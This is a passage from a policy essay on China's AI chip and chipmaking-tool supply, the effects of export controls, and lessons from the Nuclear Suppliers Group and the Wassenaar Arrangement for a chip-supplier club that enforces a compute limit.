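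Yields are even less certain. A rumour that 60–70% of SMIC's 5-nanometre chips were usable seems to have started with a Chinese blogger, and Wccftech reported that another leaker's source thought the blogger had made it up. Epoch assumes, only for illustration, that 70% of small phone processors work. At the same defect density, about 35% of the larger pieces of silicon in an Ascend 950 would work.

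A wafer has room for about 140 of these pieces, and each Ascend 950 needs two, so a 35% yield gives about 25 chips per wafer. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table would then take about 3,600 wafers a month. SMIC could supply that many even on the lower estimate, so this rough check suggests that its wafer supply does not limit Huawei.

But other customers want the same production lines. If Huawei's phones used 40 million small processors a year, they would take another 10,000 wafers a month. On Nikkei's figure, that would leave about 6,000 for all other Chinese designers combined. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on China than the country's ability to design chips. SemiAnalysis's figure, by contrast, would leave plenty of capacity, and memory would remain the limit.

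Huawei is also building its own factories, which SemiAnalysis expected to rival SMIC's capacity as early as 2026. Inspectors would have more sites to visit, and not all of these factories are under US export controls.

### Chipmaking machines

Nearly all of these chips come from foreign machines. China began producing its own immersion lithography machines this summer, but *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes their commercial deployment as limited. The plan is for five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first buyers. Those numbers are from The Information, as reported by the Russian trade site CNews in *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026).

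Twenty-five machines could matter, even though ASML has installed more than 300 in China, because AI chips need few of them. On paper, three machines could print every Ascend 950 that Huawei makes this year. Those chips take 3,600 wafers a month. Without EUV, a wafer at this level goes through a lithography machine perhaps 35 times, which makes about 126,000 passes a month. A machine that handled 100 wafers an hour and ran 70% of the time would manage about 50,000.

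The harder part for SMIC is lining up repeated exposures of the same layer to within a few nanometres, and there is no public evidence that Chinese lithography machines can do this in volume. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, points out that China announced an older type of lithography machine a few years ago, and that he has yet to hear of a factory using it in mass production (quoted in Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

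Chipmaking also involves many steps besides lithography. One is stacking chips, which HBM requires and which Huawei plans to use to fit more transistors into its processors. Many of the stacking tools Epoch lists come from suppliers such as DISCO in Japan, Besi in the Netherlands and EV Group in Austria, and US export controls do not cover most of them. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first half of the year. Huawei does not expect to stack the processors in its Ascends until 2030, so the Netherlands and Japan may gain some new influence over Chinese production while they lose influence over older machines. But the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled a competing machine in March.

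### The EUV programme

China's EUV programme is much further from production. Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, recently showed a prototype light source that produces 15 watts, compared with about 250 watts for ASML's, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The company claims that 90% of the components are Chinese and that a commercial version is three to five years away. A working machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and a stage that moves the wafer without disturbing the pattern.

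The Korean experts Jo consulted doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade, in line with the UBS estimate above. Epoch does not expect one before 2030. These forecasts rely on public information, so they could miss a secret programme, but even a successful prototype would need years of work before a factory could depend on it.

### If servicing stopped

Some of China's current AI chip output, such as Ascend chips with smuggled memory, would end if foreign deliveries stopped. Most of the rest would continue for a while on foreign machines already installed. Very little could continue for several years without foreign parts and engineers.

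| Part | What China has | If foreign sales and servicing stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Somewhere between 20,000 and 60,000 advanced wafers a month | Continues on ASML and other foreign machines; yields fall after 12–18 months |
| HBM | Enough for about 240,000 Ascends in 2026 | Continues on foreign machines; expansion slows once stockpiled machines run out |
| Immersion machines | 5 planned for 2026, 20 for 2027 | Continues if the components are Chinese, which is unclear |
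| EUV machines | Parts and prototypes | No production to lose |

Chinese firms bought more than $13 billion of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. IO+ also reports that CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC have stockpiled enough chipmaking machines for three years of expansion. A ban on machine sales starting now might therefore not slow Chinese memory production until about 2029.

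The estimate that yields fall 12 to 18 months after servicing ends is also uncertain, because nobody has tried a complete cutoff. The 2024 Tom's Hardware article *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that SMIC's best machines might be inoperable by 2025 without maintenance. But ASML can still provide basic maintenance, so that warning has not been tested. Tom's Hardware also reports that Chinese factories have found outside help with upgrades that ASML is not allowed to perform.

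A servicing cutoff would probably hurt China's chip industry as a whole much more than it would hurt a small programme with priority access to the remaining machines. If three lithography machines are enough for a year's supply of Ascend 950s, the government could strip others for parts to keep those three running. Some parts wear out in every machine, so this would eventually fail, but it might work for several years. Ending servicing would therefore do little to stop a government that had decided to cheat whatever the consequences.

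### Do export controls speed up substitution?

Some critics think the controls are using up the leverage that US allies have over China. A Chinese chip designer that can buy from TSMC and SK hynix has little reason to put up with inferior local suppliers. Once it loses access to those foreign companies, it buys from SMIC and CXMT, which use the money to improve. Brookings makes a similar argument, that strict controls let increasingly capable Chinese chips replace American ones. Brookings also assumed that AI progress had levelled off. Later models have continued to improve, but the argument about markets does not depend on that assumption. The Cairo Review likewise points to Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole supply chain inside China.

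SMIC's factories ran at 68.1% of capacity in early 2023 and at 93.7% in the second quarter of 2026, and its profit nearly tripled in a year. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* attributes most of the change to export controls that gave SMIC a captive market. It also cites a Bloomberg Intelligence survey in which 60 Chinese technology executives expected local chips to take 46% of their firms' AI chip budgets over the next year, up from 30%. But the rise in demand for SMIC's chips came mostly from supporting chips, such as those that manage power, so its results are weaker evidence about AI processors than they first appear.

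Defenders of the controls reply that spending more won't help China if nobody will sell it what it needs. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia under the present restrictions, and cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. Epoch also concludes that the controls have made competition much harder for Huawei by limiting its memory supply and keeping SMIC on older processes. Beijing also wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, and set up its first national chip fund in 2014.

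*SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), from the Chinese state press, cites industry observers who call substitution irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. If they are right, relaxing the controls would not preserve the suppliers' leverage for long, which unintentionally supports the defenders of the controls. However, the claim also suits Beijing, which would like Washington to think that the controls are pointless.

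Both sides could be right over different periods. Without the memory controls of December 2024, Huawei could have kept buying Korean HBM and would probably have made more chips in 2026, while CXMT would have had fewer guaranteed customers. The controls seem to have reduced China's current chip output while making its later output less dependent on foreign suppliers. That tradeoff is awkward for a compute limit, which might not start until the later period.

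### Bring suppliers in now, or inspect Chinese factories?

People draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. Some conclude that the supplier states should act while China still needs them. McGuire (2025) testified to Congress that advanced Chinese factories still rely on allied machines, components and servicing. He called for restrictions on the whole country because Chinese firms can get around lists of named companies. He wants to keep China behind rather than negotiate a cap, but the same dependence would matter in a negotiation.

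The opposite conclusion is that this leverage is already fading, so negotiators should focus on getting inspectors into Chinese factories. The table below shows how much hidden production would matter. It uses the earlier result that, in four months, about 100 H100-equivalents can perform 10²⁴ FLOP and about 100,000 can perform 10²⁷.

| Huawei's output in one year | H100-equivalents | Hidden share that breaks a 10²⁴ cap | Hidden share that breaks a 10²⁷ cap |
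|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all memory sources | 880,000 | 0.01% | 11% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | 0.01% | 10% |
| 2030, optimistic case | 12–18 million | Under 0.001% | 0.6–0.8% |

Since Ascends are less efficient in training than their rated speed suggests, the real shares would be somewhat higher. Even so, a few hundred hidden Ascends would be enough to exceed a 10²⁴ cap in any of these years. No supplier could detect so few from its own sales of machines or memory, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories from the start. Under a 10²⁷ cap, looser checks would probably be enough until about 2028, but inspectors would need much closer ones by 2030 if production then grew as fast as in Epoch's optimistic case.

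The case for inspection is therefore strong whether or not suppliers are losing their leverage. South Korea's records already provide little information about Chinese production, because only about a third of this year's Ascends contain foreign HBM. Once the stockpile is gone, most of the remaining foreign HBM will be smuggled memory that can't be identified from the official buyer's records.

The foreign suppliers still matter. The jump from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 to 12 million or more in 2030 depends on new factories, and many of their machines would have to come from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States unless Chinese toolmakers improve very quickly. Because China has three years of machines in storage, the suppliers would have to stop selling soon to affect production in 2030. If they waited until Chinese firms could make immersion machines in high volume, which UBS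 forecasts will happen between 2028 and 2031, China might no longer need much of what they were withholding.

The supplier states' leverage may also get inspectors into SMIC's factories, since access to machines and servicing is one of the few things Beijing might accept in return. Ahn suspects that China publicises its EUV prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies to lift their restrictions. If so, Beijing still wants the foreign machines enough to bargain for them, and it would accept more inspection in exchange for them in 2027 than in 2031.

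## What the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement show

Governments that sell dangerous goods have coordinated their sales before. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which first met in 1975, sets common conditions for selling reactors, uranium and the equipment to process it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996, keeps common lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Some chipmaking machines are on its lists.

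The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the closest precedent for letting the supplier states join a compute limit late. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a treaty and gathered the other suppliers several years later. The Wassenaar Arrangement better shows what happens when a group that includes a rival has to keep a technical control list up to date.

### From the 1968 treaty to the London meetings

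The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites and audit their nuclear material, a system called "safeguards". All members promised not to sell countries without nuclear weapons any nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing it, unless safeguards applied. The treaty did not define "especially designed or prepared".

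From 1971 a group of exporters met under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to agree on a definition. The Zangger Committee wanted export conditions that preserved fair commercial competition, and it agreed that its decisions would not be legally binding on members. Its main product was a list of goods. British officials tried to keep the list short and limited to items that were easy to recognise and essential to a reactor, according to *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023), a summary of a Foreign Office file. The list included complete reactors but not coolant pumps or casks for spent fuel.

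France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the NPT and stayed out of the committee. In March 1974 the National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee warned the White House in its *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974) that other exporters might ignore the list if they thought France would undercut them.

Two months later, India exploded a nuclear device. The nuclear historian Isabelle Anstey points out that India had legally imported the material it used from Canada and the United States, supposedly for civilian purposes. No safeguards covered the Canadian reactor, partly because Canada had agreed to supply it before the IAEA existed.

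Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, decided to bring the main suppliers together. The historian William Burr's collection for the National Security Archive, *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), covers the negotiations. Kissinger chose a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters over a large public conference. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union. American officials assumed that the Soviet Union should be there from the start, although it was not yet a major exporter.

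By December 1974 the Soviet Union had agreed to attend, but France did not agree until April 1975. West Germany would come only if France did, and Japan was unlikely to come without France, so the French could set terms. Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect contracts already signed and that its meetings would be confidential. The seven governments met in London on 25 April 1975.

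By November they had agreed on guidelines for exports. They kept the guidelines secret for two years, but exporters could hardly comply with rules they had not seen, and governments outside the group suspected a cartel. In February 1978, almost ten years after the treaty, the IAEA published the guidelines on behalf of the group, which by then included fifteen governments.

### How a trigger list works

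The NSG built on the Zangger Committee's list, known as a trigger list because selling anything on it triggers conditions for the buyer. Suppose that a country without nuclear weapons wanted to buy a Canadian reactor in 1978:

1. Canada would check whether the reactor was on the list. Complete reactors were.
2. The buyer's government would promise the Canadian government not to use the reactor for any nuclear explosive.
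3. The buyer would let the IAEA inspect the reactor and account for the material it produced.
4. The buyer would have to guard the site, and could pass the equipment on only to someone who accepted similar conditions.

Suppliers agreed to show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants because both can produce material for a bomb. Enrichment plants raise the concentration of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used fuel. A buyer could not use an imported enrichment plant to enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent.

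The trigger list allows the trade but gives buyers a reason to admit inspectors, and a compute limit could use chips in the same way. Taiwan, for example, could release packaged AI processors only to data centres that had agreed to monitoring. But the nuclear suppliers could rely on the IAEA, which had existed since 1957. No comparable body inspects data centres, so the parties to a compute limit would have to create one before a trigger list for chips could have much effect.

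The founders of the NSG argued most about how much of a buyer's nuclear programme inspectors should see. Under "project safeguards", a country with one imported reactor and one home-built reactor had to open only the imported one. Under "full-scope safeguards", it had to open both. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted the full-scope rule, though Kissinger would not risk losing France over it. French officials said the rule would impose the NPT's obligations on countries that had chosen not to sign. In August 1975 Britain explored a compromise that would place any facility handling safeguarded material under safeguards. The group could not agree on full-scope safeguards, so the published guidelines did not require them.

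Suppliers under a compute limit would also have to decide whether to ask for monitoring of all a buyer's chips or only the new ones. If a third country with 10,000 undeclared H100-equivalents ordered another 10,000, and the supplier asked for monitoring of only the new chips, the old ones could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day at the rate MIRI's researchers assume. A full-scope rule would require the country to declare its old chips before it could buy new ones. This would help with existing chips, which supplier records cover badly, but it would not work on a buyer that already had enough chips.

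### Thirteen years without a full meeting

The NSG held a full meeting in September 1977 and did not hold another until March 1991. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses British archives to explain why. The obstacle was France, an American ally, which would not accept full-scope safeguards and feared that more meetings would anger developing countries. Jimmy Carter's administration had also become more interested in discouraging reprocessing and moved that discussion to a separate international study. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union, America's main rival, all wanted the group to keep meeting.

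Pakistan benefited from the interruption. A. Q. Khan, an engineer, had obtained European designs for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The trigger list covered complete enrichment plants, so Pakistan bought parts, including inverters, which control the supply of electricity to motors. Ordinary inverters run lifts and factory machinery, but a few high-frequency types also suit centrifuges. The list did not cover these inverters because they were not specially designed for nuclear use.

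Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, but it did not decide to control their export until the autumn of 1978. One Department of Trade official accepted the decision reluctantly because he doubted it would work and expected it to harm ordinary trade. Britain then had to approach other governments separately, starting with five countries whose companies were known to make inverters and moving on to six more whose companies might be able to make them. By then, according to Stewart, Pakistan had working centrifuges.

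Britain did not take the matter to the NSG because France preferred informal contacts and British officials worried that the Soviet Union would exploit the issue to draw Pakistan closer. Soviet membership gave the NSG more influence, but it also made members more careful about what they told each other. Under a compute limit, American officials might face a similar choice if they discovered a hidden cluster in a country friendly to China, because telling the whole group could reveal an intelligence source to Beijing.

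In 1991, after the Gulf War, the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme gave governments a reason to act. The group met in The Hague that March, and a working group drafted controls on dual-use goods in four meetings over nine months. In April 1992, in Warsaw, the members adopted those controls and a full-scope safeguards rule. France had decided to join the NPT and no longer objected. The members also set up annual meetings and a system for telling each other about refused sales.

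NSG members had known about the dual-use problem since the 1970s. They fixed it in about a year once they wanted to, and Stewart argues that the group could have coordinated controls much earlier if it had kept meeting. For a compute limit, this suggests that suppliers should have a standing forum even while they disagree about its most important rule. The NSG had 29 members by June 1993, according to *Page 91 from FCO 177-1350* (2023), a summary of another British file. It now has 48.

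### Sales that escaped the rules

Kissinger's promise to France left the most worrying deals of the time untouched. West Germany had agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology, and France had agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant. The United States had to argue against each sale separately. France eventually cancelled its contract, but West Germany went ahead with its sale.

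The 1992 rules also let members honour existing contracts. Russia relied on a 1988 Soviet agreement when it sold India two large reactors at Kudankulam, although India had not accepted full-scope safeguards.

An exemption for existing contracts could do more damage in the chip industry, because chipmakers plan machine purchases years ahead. If the Netherlands joined a compute limit in 2027 but exempted signed orders, new machines might keep arriving at unmonitored factories for three years.

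The best-known exception was for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. George W. Bush's administration wanted to open nuclear trade with India and asked the NSG to waive the full-scope rule, the group's main condition. India offered to put its civilian reactors under safeguards while keeping its military sites closed, and repeated its promise not to test. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted, but they gave way under heavy American pressure. The group approved the waiver in September 2008, which allowed India to buy reactors.

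China made its own exception for Pakistan. When it joined the NSG in 2004, it was already helping to build reactors at Chashma in Pakistan. In 2010 it emerged that Chinese companies would build two more there. China said an agreement from before 2004 covered them, but other members doubted this. China later supplied two larger reactors near Karachi. The IAEA inspects these plants but not Pakistan's military sites, so the 1992 rule should have prevented new sales like these. The NSG had no way to punish China.

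Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017) that the group avoided contests between the great powers until the 1990s and that the question of India then brought them in. In both the Indian and Pakistani cases, a great power wanted to help a partner and sold to it openly. A compute limit could fail in the same way if Washington exempted an ally or Beijing exempted a customer, because unmonitored chips that arrived legally would be as useful for a forbidden training run as smuggled ones.

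### When suppliers form a cartel

Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the logic of the nuclear market* (2019) offers a general theory of when nuclear suppliers cooperate. Suppliers compete for market share, so a buyer can play them off against each other and get better technology with fewer conditions. In the 1950s, India told British, French and Canadian officials enough about its other negotiations to keep them all bidding. Britain gave India the design of a better research reactor than France had offered, and more control over the technology.

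Great powers want to stop this because they do not want more nuclear-armed states. They can form a cartel whose members all apply the same conditions. In Gheorghe's theory, forming one is easiest when one power dominates and hardest when several compete intensely. Two great powers can run a strong cartel if their rivalry is mild, but only a weak one if it is intense.

The dates when countries built nuclear weapons fit this argument. Seven of the ten countries that have built them did so between 1945 and 1974, two more between 1975 and 1990, when relations between the superpowers were usually better, and only North Korea since then. Gheorghe also describes how South Korea tried to buy a French reprocessing plant and a Canadian reactor in the 1970s. Under American pressure, France agreed to withdraw its offer in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactor, and the United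 States threatened to cut off funding for reactors it had already sold to South Korea.

Gheorghe calls the NSG a "highly effective" cartel from 1975, which is hard to reconcile with Stewart's account of a group that stopped meeting and let Pakistan buy what it needed. They disagree partly because Gheorghe's data cover sales of entire facilities and leave out components, so Pakistan's inverters would not appear in them. The cartel could have stopped most sales of complete enrichment plants while a determined buyer assembled one from parts.

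Gheorghe's theory may also overstate the group's effect. The pressure on South Korea came mainly from Washington, and much of it came before the guidelines took effect in January 1976. The NPT was also gaining members in these years. Only ten countries acquired nuclear weapons in seventy years, so these causes are difficult to separate.

On this theory, the United States and China are poorly placed to run a cartel today. Bryan Early (2020) notes in a review that the theory predicts the greatest supply-side risk of nuclear proliferation in the emerging multipolar period. But if the two countries had already signed a compute limit, their rivalry would presumably have eased enough for them to cooperate on compute. The theory therefore implies that they should reach agreement first and then press the suppliers together. A supplier group formed while they were still hostile would probably be aligned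 with one of them.

Hibbs is more optimistic that rivals can cooperate. He writes, in a passage Gheorghe quotes, that the superpowers cooperated on nuclear exports without interruption during the Cold War, despite their other disputes. They did agree on a lot, but the NSG held no full meetings in the early 1980s, when relations were at their worst since the 1960s, so the group was hardly tested.

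### From COCOM to Wassenaar

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) was much stricter, and it excluded the rivals. From about 1950, the United States and its allies met in Paris to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc and China. A Dutch company could sell a listed machine to Moscow only if every other member state agreed. Stewart found that in 1975 France cited COCOM as an example of what it did not want for nuclear trade.

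Members could not veto a sale they did not know about. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway used false export papers to sell the Soviet Union equipment for milling quieter submarine propellers. The sales were discovered only after the machines had been running for some time.

COCOM closed in March 1994 because the Soviet Union no longer existed and the members wanted Russia as a partner in export control. In December 1995, 28 governments meeting at Wassenaar in the Netherlands agreed on a successor, which started work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. India became the 42nd member in December 2017. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are members, but China and Taiwan are not. Taiwan could hardly join, since most members do not recognise it as a state, but it uses the Wassenaar lists in its export law.

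To add an item to the list, a member proposes a technical description, such as a type of machine and its minimum precision. Experts from the member governments argue over the wording, usually for many months. All 42 governments must then agree, and each one adds the item to its national law.

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, each member government decides for itself whether to license the export of a listed item. If the United States refuses to license the sale of a listed machine to a Chinese factory, Japan can still license the sale of a similar one. For the more sensitive goods, a member that approves a sale after another has refused an essentially identical one is supposed to notify the others, but it can do so after approving the sale.

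The Wassenaar list is still useful to a government that already wants to refuse an export. EUV machines were on it, so the Netherlands needed no new law in 2019 to keep ASML from shipping one to China. In 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments controlled other chipmaking machines through their national lists instead.

### What happened after 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and most Wassenaar members soon stopped selling it advanced technology. But Wassenaar's founding document contains no procedure for expelling a member, and Russia kept its seat and its power to block changes to the control lists. Members continued to agree on smaller revisions each year, while proposals to control several new technologies stalled.

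In 2024, like-minded governments got around the problem by adding the stalled items to their own national lists, with nearly the same technical descriptions. French controls took effect in March, British ones in April, Canadian ones in July and American ones in September. Japan and several other members also acted. The items included quantum computers, equipment for making advanced chips and the technology for a new type of transistor. Several governments set the same unusual threshold for quantum computers, starting at 34 qubits (the basic units of such a machine) with low error rates. They had evidently coordinated the text, though they signed no public agreement.

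The American rule also rewards governments that adopt equivalent controls by letting exporters ship many of the newly controlled items to their countries without a licence. Wassenaar offers its members no benefit as concrete as this.

In September 2025 the European Commission added many of the same goods to the EU's common control list, effective that November. This was a considerable change, because the list had previously followed what Wassenaar and similar groups agreed. Russia was still a Wassenaar member at the end of 2025. The main American chip initiatives of 2026, including the MATCH Act and the rule on data centres abroad, have not gone through Wassenaar either.

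These parallel controls let the like-minded governments act faster, but this method suits controls aimed at a country outside the group. Under a compute limit, China would have to help decide which chips are covered. If every change to the list needed consensus, China could block an update that added a new Huawei processor, and the United States could block one that added a new Nvidia processor.

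Delay would also matter more for chips than for reactors, because chip designs change quickly. After the United States set performance thresholds for exports to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fall just below them. Washington closed that gap a year later, and could act that quickly because it did not need anyone else's consent. A joint list would need either a formula that covers new chips automatically, such as one based on total processing performance, or a small technical body that can update the list by majority vote.

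### The two groups compared

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals inside** | Soviet Union from 1975; China from 2004 | Russia from 1996; China has never joined |
| **What led to it** | India's test in 1974; Iraq's programme led to its revival in 1991 | The end of COCOM in 1994 |
| **Force of the rules** | Not legally binding; common conditions for buyers; exceptions by consensus | Not legally binding; common lists; each member decides on licences |
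| **Length of gaps** | About 16 years for dual-use goods; 17 for full-scope safeguards | About two years with no forum after COCOM; about two more before parallel controls in 2024 |

Neither group's rules are legally binding, but the NSG's are stricter. A Wassenaar member can grant or refuse a licence for any reason, whereas an NSG member is supposed to refuse a reactor sale unless the buyer accepts inspections. Other NSG members can therefore at least see when a sale breaks the rules. China felt a need to justify its reactor sales to Pakistan, even if few governments believed the justification.

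For chips, even the shorter gaps would be too long. If the world's output of AI computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips shipped during a two-year gap would make up about 84% of all the capacity ever shipped by the end of it. Over a 16-year gap, the technology would change beyond recognition.

### How far AI chips resemble nuclear goods

One clear advantage of the chip industry over the nuclear trade of the 1970s is that it has fewer sellers. Gheorghe reports that by the mid-1970s China, Italy, Pakistan, South Africa and West Germany had joined the older nuclear exporters. She calculates that a buyer with ten possible suppliers could choose four to compete against each other in 210 ways. A buyer of high-bandwidth memory has three main suppliers, and so only three possible pairs. ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, so their buyers have no competing seller. A supplier cartel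 for chips would need few members, and each could easily notice if another broke the agreement.

The number of goods is much less favourable for chip controls. Gheorghe traced the suppliers of about 1,700 nuclear facilities worldwide over some seventy years: 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Inspectors can visit every one that a government declares. By contrast, chipmakers will produce the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s in 2026. Lithography machines fit the old trigger list better because they are large and identifiable, and ASML ships only a few hundred a year. Individual chips are more like Pakistan's inverters, which were small and easy to resell.

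Chips also have no physical property that separates permitted from forbidden use. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium enriched to around 5%, while a bomb usually needs about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference in a sample. An H100 that serves a bank's customers is identical to one in a forbidden training run, so a supplier can't prevent misuse by selling weaker chips without also making them less useful to legitimate buyers.

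Those honest buyers account for nearly all demand. Nuclear exports mattered to the suppliers of the 1970s, and Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, complained to Kissinger about "crass business interests". But no exporter's economy depended on reactor sales the way Taiwan's now depends on chips. A condition that slowed every large sale by a month would meet much more resistance today, so suppliers using a trigger list for chips would need to clear ordinary buyers quickly.

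The nuclear export guidelines of the 1970s also did not constrain the great powers. They applied only to exports to countries without nuclear weapons, and Britain made sure that they would not affect its status as a nuclear power. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building warheads while restricting other countries. When they did limit their own weapons, they used separate treaties with separate inspections. The NSG is therefore a reasonable model for keeping third countries from exceeding a compute limit, but it offers little guidance on binding the United States and China.

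The superpowers could wait for the other nuclear suppliers partly because they controlled so much of the supply themselves. The United States was the leading exporter, and France depended on it for highly enriched uranium, which gave Washington some influence in Paris. The Soviet Union could make everything its own programme needed and could restrain its allies. In the chip industry, Washington has comparable influence through American machines and software, but China has no similar influence over ASML or TSMC. If the supplier states joined seven years after a compute limit began, as the nuclear suppliers did after the NPT, China would have to rely on American export law in the meantime.

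## A club of chip-supplying states

The supplier states could coordinate their sales before the United States and China reach an agreement. A chip-supplier club is a group of governments that set common conditions for selling AI chips and the means of making them. Members would get advanced chips on easy terms, and governments that rejected the rules would get few or none. The club could substitute for a US–China agreement or help enforce one.

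### How a club would handle an order

A cloud company outside the club might try to buy 5,000 AI processors, which would cost about $155 million at 2025 prices, from a server maker in Taiwan or a distributor in Japan. If the club's members have agreed on a list of controlled goods, the seller needs a licence in either place.

The licensing government then checks what the buyer's government has accepted. A strict club would sell only to members, while a looser one would sell to any country that agreed to register each chip, admit inspectors and ask permission before a chip was transferred. Even this modest order of 5,000 H100s would matter under a strict compute limit, since the chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days at the rate MIRI's researchers assume.

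If Taiwan refuses an order, it tells the other members who the buyer was and what the buyer wanted, and they agree not to fill the order without consulting Taiwan. Otherwise the buyer could try Japan next. If Taiwan approves the order, it enters the chips' serial numbers in a shared register, so an official who later finds one of the chips in another country knows it has moved. The club would need similar rules for rented computing, because a company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them in a member's data centre.

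Some kinds of undercutting are difficult in the chip industry. A country that wants its own advanced factory needs lithography machines from the Netherlands, coating machines from Japan and much else from the United States. Any one of these three suppliers can stop the project by refusing to sell, so the club doesn't need every member to be reliable. Undercutting is a greater danger where members sell similar goods, such as memory or immersion lithography machines. Toolmakers' sales to China under the 2022–24 controls already showed this weakness.

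### Why join, and why cheat

Exclusion would quickly hurt a country if chip production kept growing 2.5-fold a year. A country that had 5% of the world's computing capacity and then received no new chips would have about 2% after one year and 0.8% after two.

This incentive gets weaker as the compute limit gets stricter. Under a 10²⁷ FLOP cap, most governments would still want as many chips as they could get. Under the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ FLOP cap, they could use new chips to run existing models but not to train better ones, so fewer of them would open their data centres to inspectors in return for chips.

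Access to chips is also a stronger incentive for buyers than for suppliers. It might well persuade India or Qatar to accept inspections, but Taiwan already makes the chips. Supplier states would probably ask for other things, such as compensation for lost sales, help against Chinese retaliation, or a vote on which goods the club controls.

Once inside, a member profits from selling to an outsider if:

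gain from the sale > chance of detection × cost of the punishment

If a forbidden sale would earn $1 billion and the punishment would cost $20 billion, cheating pays only when the chance of detection is below 5%. Keeping a shared register and comparing the number of memory stacks shipped with the number of processors would help keep the chance of detection above that level.

Punishment is harder to arrange. The club could easily expel Qatar and stop selling it chips. But expelling Taiwan would cut off most of the other members' own chip supply, and expelling the Netherlands would cut off their supply of EUV machines. Taiwan and the Netherlands know this, and if they expected a penalty of at most $2 billion, the chance of detection would have to exceed 50% to deter the same sale. The members whose cheating would do the most damage are therefore the hardest to punish, although they depend on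 one another for machines and materials and none could do well alone.

### Proposed designs

In *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024), a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, proposes a club that would start with the United States and its democratic allies. Members would make three commitments: to regulate the most advanced AI at home, to share its benefits widely, and to stop non-members from undermining the other two. Export controls on chips and cloud computing would support the third commitment. O'Keefe puts the share of the chip supply chain held by the United States and its democratic allies at more than 90% by value.

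The group would at first look much like COCOM, the Cold War export-control committee, but O'Keefe suggests procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of its more powerful members. The Dutch would presumably welcome such checks after their experience with the MATCH Act. Each member would write common safety standards into its own law. Experts from a central body would inspect the results, and members would review one another. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and AI software.

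Under *Chips for Peace*, members would test advanced models for dangerous capabilities and restrict the ones that failed. The plan sets no ceiling on computation, so a company could train a model of any size if it met the safety standards. O'Keefe thinks the plan works best when private companies do most of the development, because governments may go easy on their own projects and national champions. A race between the United States and China would make it harder to keep development mostly private.

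Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, ties chip sales to a certificate. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to certify how each country regulates advanced AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique ID and an entry in a registry.
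2. Records follow chips from owner to owner, with random audits.
3. Chips carry built-in hardware features that support the agreement.
4. The agreement expands to reinforce the agency's safeguards and monitoring.

This order would suit a compute limit quite well, because the registry would start counting new chips before governments had agreed on a cap. Belfield argues that the industry's concentration makes the task easier than its nuclear equivalent. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, and a typical AI chip lasts only three to six years.

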